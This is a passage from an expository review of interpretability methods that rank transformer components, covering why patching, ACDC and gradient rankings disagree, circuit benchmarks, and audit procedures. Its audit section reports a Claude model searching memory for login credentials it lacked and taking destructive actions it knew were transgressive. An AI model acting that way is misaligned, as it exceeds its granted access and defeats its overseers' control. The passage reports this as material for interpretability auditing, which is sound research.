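KL divergence changes when any token's probability changes, so a head that affects grammar may outrank one that helps choose between the names. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable metric for finding circuits, but Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with it.

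Normalisation can also distort an average. Wu and colleagues studied one subject–verb prompt on which a circuit's normalised error was 0.27 with 31 connections and about 80 with more. They traced such extreme values to prompts where the metric hardly changes between the clean and corrupted versions, so the error is divided by a number near zero. Averaging across prompts before dividing keeps a few of these prompts from dominating the result.

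### How the corruption changes the order

Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the second mention of the repeated name on IOI in two ways, by swapping it for the other name and by adding random noise to its token vector. With probability as the metric, swapping detected one of the three main name movers and three of the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Adding noise detected none of those name movers and two of the steering heads.

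The noise seems to disrupt the model as well as remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. One early head that helps detect the repetition appeared to be harmful.

The results also depend on which words are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every technique found all three name movers. They recommend trying several choices because each traces different information through the model.

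The strength of the noise also affects the result. Méloux and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. They argue that changing the strength changes what is being tested, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

### Different circuits, one mechanism?

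In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In their main task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The rule is the same for any words, so they varied only how common the words were in the training data.

Researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a set amount. They ran it on five Pythia models, using three samples from each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

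Circuits from two samples of the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The index was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for circuits from different bands, so most of the variation came from repeating the procedure on new prompts.

These figures are also a baseline for disagreement between methods. In the largest model, ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size had an index of 0.28, while two ACDC runs reached only 0.39. In all five models, the overlap between the two methods was 71% to 75% of the overlap between two runs of ACDC. By contrast, on one of Feldhus and colleagues' tasks, results from two halves of the data agreed much more closely than results from the two methods, so more of the disagreement there came from the difference in methods.

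Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits differ in function by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared, adding those found in only one band, and measuring accuracy on every band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have raised accuracy most on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band.

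To check that a test like this can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models where ablation had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.21 between rules and 0.79 within a rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

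Some results fit the idea of a single mechanism less well. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits from rarer words.

They also found a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for each band's own connections. They argue that resample ablation produces this advantage, because it disappears with zero ablation. But zero ablation left models with 410 million or more parameters near chance, where a difference would be hard to see. With mean ablation, the advantage was larger in the three biggest models, though not statistically significant. In Pythia-1b it rose from 2.8 to 6.9 points. Each band's own connections may therefore still make a small specialised contribution.

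The argument also applies only to circuits that mostly reproduce the full model's behavior. GPT-2 small's bootstrapped IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 11% of prompts, so they could plausibly be versions of one mechanism. The Llama circuits that disagreed on two-thirds of prompts are not good evidence of any mechanism.

A list of important heads may be more stable than a list of the connections between them. In Pythia-1b, every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues classed as an induction head belonged to the core shared by all conditions, but only about 1% of the connections found in a single band recurred in all three samples. This fits the high reuse of heads and MLP blocks across prompts.

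### Changes of template

The copying task is designed to need only one rule, so it can't be used to test whether a model changes its mechanism when sentence structure changes. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split among IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a clustering method that separates IOI prompts with two people from those with three, without using labels for the number of people.

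Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. Low overlap alone doesn't establish this, as the copying experiments show. They do give one example of a circuit's effect changing between prompts. A circuit found on one prompt was patched to encourage plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. A systematic test would add each template's own connections to a shared core and measure the gain on every other template.

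The high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found between paraphrases doesn't rule out separate mechanisms either. They averaged scores over many prompts, and averages over similar mixes of templates can match even if the model uses a different circuit for each template.

### A ranking built from paraphrases

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, designed a score around what paraphrases have in common. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks heads and MLP weight matrices without corrupted prompts:

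1. **Average over paraphrases.** For each of 100 examples, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases, and average the five results.
2. **Find shared directions.** In each layer, stack the 100 averaged gradients for the attention heads, and do the same for the MLP. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, then identifies the few that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
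3. **Score each part.** Measure how much each head or matrix contributes to those directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by how closely the 100 gradients for its group point the same way.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, patching the top-ranked heads had about as much effect as patching those chosen by attribution patching or EAP-IG, and sometimes more. For IOI, the top ten heads were all in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified, as were the top ten from EAP-IG. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than a random order, so the gain came from the analysis of directions.

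These results show that the method finds heads that matter, but measuring consistency directly would require repeating the analysis with new paraphrases and comparing the rankings. Averaging can also hide a change of mechanism. If a model uses head A for half of the paraphrases and head B for the other half, the method may rank both highly every time, although no single prompt relies on both.

A procedure can guarantee some stability without showing that the selected components are the ones that matter. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that repeats the selection on many randomly reduced datasets, keeps the components that appear often enough and abstains on borderline cases. On 100 classes of images, the circuits stayed highly stable across 40 random seeds. Repeating the selection protects against chance inclusions, but it does not remove a component that the method overrates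 on every sample. A list that ordered components by layer number would be perfectly stable, so a ranking also has to predict the effects of interventions on the model.

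## Is there a correct ranking to compare against?

Researchers don't know the correct ranking of components for any model trained on ordinary text, which makes it hard to judge between two conflicting rankings. Some have therefore built small transformers whose algorithm they know in advance and tested attribution methods on those.

### A compiled model with two right answers

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program exactly. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a Tracr model called X-Proportion, which computes, at each position, the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". The model has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head.

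*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* had already tested three discovery methods on this model: ACDC, a method that learned a mask over the components by gradient descent, and a gradient-based estimate similar to attribution patching. All three resampled activations or approximated doing so. None fully recovered the circuit that the paper treated as correct.

The trouble came from one connection, from the input to the attention head. The head uses it only to get each token's position, and positions are the same for every input. Resampling therefore preserves the position information and leaves the output unchanged. Zero ablation destroys that information and changes the output, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

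The paper's answer key included the connection, although the paper's methods could not have detected it. When Miller and colleagues compared the three methods with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly, as they did on a second compiled model.

Both answer keys describe the program accurately. They differ in whether they include working out positions as part of the task, and reading the program more closely cannot settle that. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until a researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

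### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, and found that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues later ran a modified test on the same circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
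| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one. The circuit specifies particular connections at particular positions, so the closest test ablates connections at specific positions. That version had a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% also means the hypothesis fails, because the circuit leaves out parts of the model that normally weaken the preference for the right name.

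The difference in the last row of the table is purely arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves differently from the model.

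Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. Researchers still treat circuits from such studies as correct when they test new methods. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, tests a new discovery method by how well it separates the components of previously published circuits from all others. The method scored higher than its competitors on IOI but lower than ACDC on the greater-than task. These scores measure agreement with the earlier circuits, which depend partly on the ablation each study used. A method that used a different ablation could therefore score lower even if it correctly identified the components that matter under that ablation.

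### What the benchmarks score

*InterpBench* (2024) provides models that are closer to ordinary transformers than compiled models are. It trained 85 transformers to follow the circuits of compiled programs, and one more to follow a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training continued until every model passed two checks on held-out inputs. Replacing a circuit component's activation with its activation from another input had to change the output as expected from the circuit, and replacing activations outside the circuit had to leave the output unchanged.

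These checks define the right answer partly by activation patching. A component outside the circuit may still supply something constant that the model needs. Zero ablation would then correctly show that the model depends on that component, but the benchmark would count this result as an error.

MIB mostly uses ordinary pretrained models, for which there is no answer key, and scores circuits by their behaviour. Mueller and colleagues take each method's top-ranked connections at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and patch everything else with its output on a fixed counterfactual prompt. Let $m(C)$ be the logit difference with circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything patched. The faithfulness of a circuit is

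$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

They summarise the results for all sizes in two ways, where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that strongly favour the right answer, while CMD (circuit-model distance) rises with any departure from the full model, so a lower CMD is better.

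Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known IOI circuit. For this model, they report the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
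| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In GPT-2 small, attribution patching did about ten times better with counterfactual values than with means or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected such an advantage, because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual values, so the result is not evidence against the claim that optimal ablation is canonical. On the known circuit, means and optimal constants did slightly better than counterfactual values.

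The conflict is clearest for exact patching, which had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Too few prompts may explain its poor result in Qwen, but that would normally pull a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the cause in GPT-2 small is probably more systematic.

### How the winner depends on the summary

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods. One entry averaged the scores of four existing methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs, but left CMD at 0.03. Another entry removed connections whose scores changed sign between bootstrap samples and made other changes to how it selected connections. It had some of the best CMD scores on IOI but did badly on multiple-choice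 questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD in Llama-3.1 8B on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 2.43 means the circuits exaggerate the behaviour. By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* led the public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This method trains directly on the quantity that CPR measures. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, patches the components that rank too low to fit, and adjusts all the scores so that the rest of the model favours the right answer more strongly.

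The same paper points out two flaws in CPR. Nothing limits how far a circuit can overshoot, so an extreme score at one size can make up for failures at others. The score also gives most of its weight to large circuits. If a random ranking recovers nothing until half of the connections are in place and then improves steadily, it still scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared those circuits with its own on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Its method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of components together and gradually raises the scores of components in the sets that do the most damage. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, but their values of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations added up to 1.0 out of a possible 12, compared with 9.1 for JuntaLearner.

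Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured how much of a behaviour disappears when they patched the circuit itself. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner did better on this test in 12, while Matryoshka did better at preserving the behaviour in 8. They attribute the pattern to training, since each method does best at the operation it was trained on. Ranking single heads by their signed scores from exact patching did about as well on average as JuntaLearner on both tests.

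These benchmarks can show that one method reproduces a behaviour better than another under counterfactual patching. They can't show whether counterfactual patching or zero ablation measures importance correctly, because a component with the same output on both prompts has no effect on the score.

### Many perfect circuits in one network

A deeper objection is that there may be more than one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly.

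They then looked for logic gates that could describe what the neurons in each circuit compute. They found 45,543 consistent descriptions, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from the algorithm did not help either. They searched the network for two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different places.

The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and none of the tested networks had exactly one description.

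XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a small part of the network can easily get them all right. Language models perform much harder tasks, and some of the results suggest that harder tasks leave fewer valid descriptions. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer valid descriptions per gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were as narrow as the XOR network, so this is limited evidence about large models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

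An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows what this means for a ranking. A model takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR (written ⊕):

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each |
| $v_6$ | 0 |

Equal terms cancel, so the model's output is always $x_2$. Keeping only $v_1$ gives the same output, and so does keeping only $v_2$ and $v_4$, because $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$. Both circuits reproduce the model's output on every input, and neither would do so if any component were removed, yet they have no components in common.

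Ablation does not break the tie, because zeroing any one of the first five components changes the output on exactly half of the inputs. A preference for the smallest circuit would put $v_1$ first, since $v_1$ alone reproduces the output. Ranking components by how many minimal circuits they appear in, where a minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains no smaller circuit that also does, would put $v_1$ behind the other four. There are five such circuits, $v_1$ alone and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$, so $v_1$ appears in one and each of the others appears in two. Knowing the model completely gives no reason to prefer one of these orders over the others.

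### Layers that rank in opposite orders

The word "important" is also ambiguous. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared two common ways to rank a model's layers. Necessity is the increase in loss when they bypass a layer. Plasticity is how much the layer's weights change when they fine-tune the model on a new task:

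$$\text{necessity}(\ell) = L(\text{model without } \ell) - L(\text{model}) \qquad \text{plasticity}(\ell) = \lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert$$

In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the two was negative on average across tasks. The early layers were the most necessary, and the late layers changed the most. In two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero. It was mostly positive in Mamba and similar models without attention, reaching 0.54 in RWKV.

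Several checks make an accidental result unlikely. The correlations stayed negative in transformers of up to 14 billion parameters when the researchers left out the first layer, which has an unusually large effect when bypassed. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, but ordinary fine-tuning on 13 models also gave negative correlations.

The plasticity ranking also predicted forgetting in transformers. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then on another, changing only six layers. Transformers forgot more of the first task when those were the six most plastic layers than when they were the six least plastic. In the Mamba-style models, the choice made no significant difference.

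Necessity and plasticity are different properties, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. The result is a strong objection to using "important" without saying for what, but it does little to show that a precise question lacks a correct answer. An engineer choosing layers to remove should expect to pick different ones from an engineer choosing layers to retrain.

### Can axioms choose the ranking?

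Instead of comparing scores to a correct ranking, a researcher could list the properties that any good score should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan did this in 2017 and offered integrated gradients as a method that meets their requirements. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because integrated gradients gives different scores for different baselines. Completeness also doesn't guarantee useful scores. *Matryoshka attribution* cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Bilodeau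 and colleagues recommend methods that optimise directly for a specific task, which again requires the researcher to choose one.

### Testing rankings by what they predict

A ranking that identifies the parts of a model that matter should help a researcher predict the results of an experiment that wasn't used to make the ranking. One such experiment is changing a stored fact by editing the MLP weights in one layer. Researchers had chosen that layer using causal tracing, the method described earlier of adding noise to the subject's name and then restoring parts of the model.

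Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing did not show which layer was best to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one. Tracing results were related to editing success in one of several other versions of the problem, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

Causal tracing may still correctly identify where restoring an activation recovers the answer. An edit only has to override the old fact, which may be possible at a layer that contributes little to recalling it. Necessity and plasticity can differ in a similar way, since the layers a model depends on need not be the easiest to change. But tracing doesn't measure whether a fact is stored in the top-ranked layer, and the editing results count against that claim.

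Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran a stricter test on attention heads. The study used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It tested heads in four steps:

1. **Necessity.** Zero each head and rank the heads by how much more they harm one kind of problem than any other.
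2. **Decodability.** Check whether a simple classifier can read the requested operation or the kind of problem from a head's output.
3. **Repair.** Zero the head, put back its original output at the positions of the prompt, and measure how much of the damage this undoes.
4. **Transfer.** Copy the head's output from, say, an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, and check whether the model now adds.

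Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three steps, but none passed the fourth. The table shows four of them. Its last column gives the change in the log probability of the answer that the copied operation would produce.

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
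| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

In the control, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the log probability rose by 1.338, more than in the first row. The head had carried over general features of the source prompt, not the instruction to add. Without the control, a researcher could easily have reported from the first row that this head selects the operation.

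Quirke describes several limits to these negative results. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem, with 25 items for each kind of problem. The test might also have missed a head that does carry an operation. In one check, adding a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, the intervention overrode an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a clear internal signal to test. The study therefore shows that the first three kinds of evidence don't guarantee the fourth, but leaves open whether any heads would pass.

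This doesn't make the ranking from the first step wrong, because zeroing those heads did harm the behaviour. The failed prediction was about the heads' role, which the ablation score did not measure.

Other predictions have succeeded. *Matryoshka attribution* took rankings of components in Llama-3.1 8B from one task and used them to select circuits for another. The rankings transferred well between several related tasks, and better when the two tasks' scores were more strongly correlated. The same two heads ranked high for subtraction, addition and counting in months.

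### Correct relative to a question

The main reply to the case against a correct ranking is that a ranking can be correct relative to a stated question. "Which heads matter for IOI?" has no single answer. But unless there is a tie, a researcher can run the model and find a single answer to "Which head, if replaced with its mean output over these prompts, lowers the average logit difference the most?" The compiled model supports this reply, because its answer key was ambiguous only until Miller and colleagues specified the ablation. All three methods then agreed with the key and with one another.

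Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic version of this view, in which researchers don't need a unique explanation as long as the one they have lets them predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits two circuits that behave identically in every test a researcher cares about, but not two rankings that lead an engineer to delete different layers, because those rankings make different predictions and researchers can decide between them with an experiment.

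To judge whether a method's ranking is correct, we need a question that comes from a purpose outside the method, such as deleting layers, editing a fact or switching off a behaviour. If the question is simply "what does this method compute?", every exact method is correct by definition. With an outside purpose, a method can fail, as causal tracing did when researchers used it to choose a layer to edit.

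A precisely stated question also allows stronger guarantees. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's. The proof covers either every input in a continuous region or every replacement value the rest of the network could take on such inputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits selected from sampled inputs stopped agreeing with the model after tiny perturbations, while the certified circuits stayed within the set distance throughout the region. The guarantee applies only to the stated region and distance, and other circuits may satisfy it too.

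Even a precise question may have an answer that is not a ranking. In the earlier model $y = ab + 0.4c$, each component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A researcher might ask which $k$ components preserve the most of the clean output when all others take their corrupted values.

| Components kept | Output |
|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.4 |
| $a$ or $b$ alone | 0 |
| $c$ with either $a$ or $b$ | 0.4 |
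| $a$ and $b$ | 1 |
| All three | 1.4 |

The best single component is $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$. No ranking can be right for both sizes, because the top two components in a ranking always include the top one. MIB's rules allow for this by letting a team submit a separate circuit for each size instead of one list of scores.

How often this happens in real models is an open question. *Matryoshka attribution* gives some evidence that it may be uncommon. Two older methods learn a separate circuit for each size and could choose unrelated ones, but most of each smaller circuit they found was contained in the larger ones. But both methods search by gradient descent and may miss the best circuit at a given size, so they could also have missed pairs like $a$ and $b$.

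## How should an audit handle rankings that disagree?

An auditor who ranks a model's components to support a safety claim may reach a different conclusion with a different attribution method. The auditor can't tell from the rankings alone which conclusion to report, because the methods may measure different things. The auditor has to start from the claim, which determines what to measure and how much evidence is enough.

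### Component scores in published audits

Few published safety claims seem to depend on a ranking of heads or layers. Where attribution scores do appear, they mostly help researchers choose what to examine, and other tests support the conclusion.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes using a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active when the model broke rules or took destructive actions. The researchers sometimes used gradient attributions to find important features. They also tested features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

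The steering results show why an audit shouldn't rely on gradients alone. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it did not have. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model refused more often, while suppressing the feature also reduced it because the model used ordinary means instead. When both directions reduce a behaviour, a gradient taken at the starting point can have the right sign for at most one of them. If the behaviour peaks at that point, the gradient is zero and a gradient score would miss the feature altogether.

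The later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) uses internal evidence in its main alignment summary. It reports that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. Anthropic would need a complete list of the features involved to claim that nothing else drives those actions, but not to claim that this awareness is present.

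An audit report can also cite internal evidence that has no bearing on its conclusions. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For some reports, the model was given readable labels for features that were active in another model, Gemma 2 2B, when it processed the passage. Given these labels along with other internal evidence, the writing model cited 93.2% of the labels, and it cited 95.9% when the evidence came from the wrong passage. Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the internal evidence.

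Yoo's activation patching on Gemma 2 2B supported much narrower conclusions. On questions about whether a text imposes an obligation, restoring the residual stream at the last token recovered 20% of the lost preference for the right answer at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8. Both averages exceeded the study's threshold of 9%, but their 95% intervals extended down to 3% and 2%. No layer passed when the prompt was worded differently or when the questions were about who holds authority.

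Other audits score a model's inputs instead of its components, sometimes with only one method. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied a model that uses clinical notes to predict whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. They used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for inputs, to find words such as "discharge" that gave the answer away. They masked those words in the training notes and retrained the model. The retrained model's probabilities were better calibrated, but it identified fewer of the patients who did go home the next day. Another method might have selected different words, although Cho and colleagues limited the choice to words on a list drawn up beforehand.

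### How practitioners choose between explanations

Researchers first studied this kind of disagreement in methods that score inputs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked for differences in the top features, their order and the direction of their effects.

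In a separate study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score. When two explanations disagreed, participants could choose one or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. Common reasons for choosing a method were that it had a better theory or was newer (33%), its output matched intuition (32%), or it suited tabular data (23%).

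Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no way to resolve disagreements at work. Of the 14 people who responded, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but the participants' reasons are still useful. One of them, matching intuition, is a particularly poor criterion for an audit, which should be able to find behaviour that nobody expected.

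*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement by adding agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, with an adjustable weight. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model as it is. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an explanation is correct if developers have trained the model to produce that agreement.

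Other researchers use disagreement to decide which predictions to investigate. *XALIGN* (2026) compares three methods on data about credit applicants. It treats agreement as evidence that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that the explanation is correct. Disagreement is treated as a sign that an analyst should investigate before acting on a prediction.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers should either test a claim that a model's explanations are stable with several methods or restrict it to the method they used. They measured how much the highlighted regions of chest X-rays changed as three image classifiers went through fine-tuning. Under LayerCAM, the regions before and after overlapped more in InceptionV3 (0.777) than in DenseNet201 (0.699). Under Grad-CAM++,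 they overlapped less in InceptionV3 (0.643) than in DenseNet201 (0.690).

The same rule makes sense for component rankings, but a second method can check the first only if both estimate the same quantity. Denoising, for example, cannot confirm or refute a claim about the effect of removing a component.

### A procedure for component claims

An auditor can deal with most disagreements in six steps:

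1. State the claim and its estimand, including the model version, the prompts, the metric and the intervention.
2. Choose methods that measure that estimand.
3. Check fast estimates by performing the intervention exactly.
4. Resample the prompts to find out how much each score could vary.
5. Ablate components together where they may substitute for one another.
6. Report each measurement separately, with its interval and how often the component stays in the top $k$.

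In the first step, Méloux and colleagues define the quantity behind an importance score as the expected effect over a whole distribution of prompts and corruptions. For noising, with the sign used for the scores above, this is

$$\mu_c = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim \mathcal{P}}\big[m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow a_c(x'))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the distribution of prompt pairs. Writing it down forces the auditor to say which prompts the claim covers, since the data contain only a sample of them.

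The model version matters because findings about one model may not hold for another, even if both make the same predictions. In a census-data example from *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a person's sex can be among the top three features for one model but not for another that makes the same prediction, so a fairness audit would raise a concern about only one of them. Similarly, Anthropic ran its internal analyses on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and cautions that the behaviours may not fully represent the final version.

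In the second step, the wording of the claim determines the measurement:

| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The model needs this component | Ablation or noising of the component |
| This component can bring the behaviour back | Denoising of the component |
| These components can replace one another | Joint ablation, compared with separate ablations |
| These components are enough by themselves | Ablation of everything else |
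| No other component has a large effect by itself | Ablation of every other component, or an upper bound |

For the fourth step, the auditor can store each component's effect on each prompt and bootstrap the averages, using the same resampled prompts for every component. This needs no new model runs if the replacement values stay fixed. For a whole set of components, the auditor can also report the mean Jaccard index between the sets from different resamples and compare it with the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest.

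In the last step, the auditor should also disclose the choices behind each score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that score inputs, on the grounds that a ranking is meaningful only relative to choices such as the reference value and the integration path. A ranking of components depends on the same kinds of choices.

### Five components, three methods

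Suppose an auditor scores five components in three ways to find out which ones a model needs for a behaviour. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the same mean replacement that the ablation uses. Each score is a share of the difference between the metric's values on the clean and corrupted prompts.

| Component | Mean ablation | Denoising | Attribution patching towards the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
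| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Mean ablation ranks the components A, D, B, C, E, while denoising ranks them B, C, A, D, E. The rank correlation is only 0.2, which shows that the rankings disagree, but the auditor has to examine the components to find out why.

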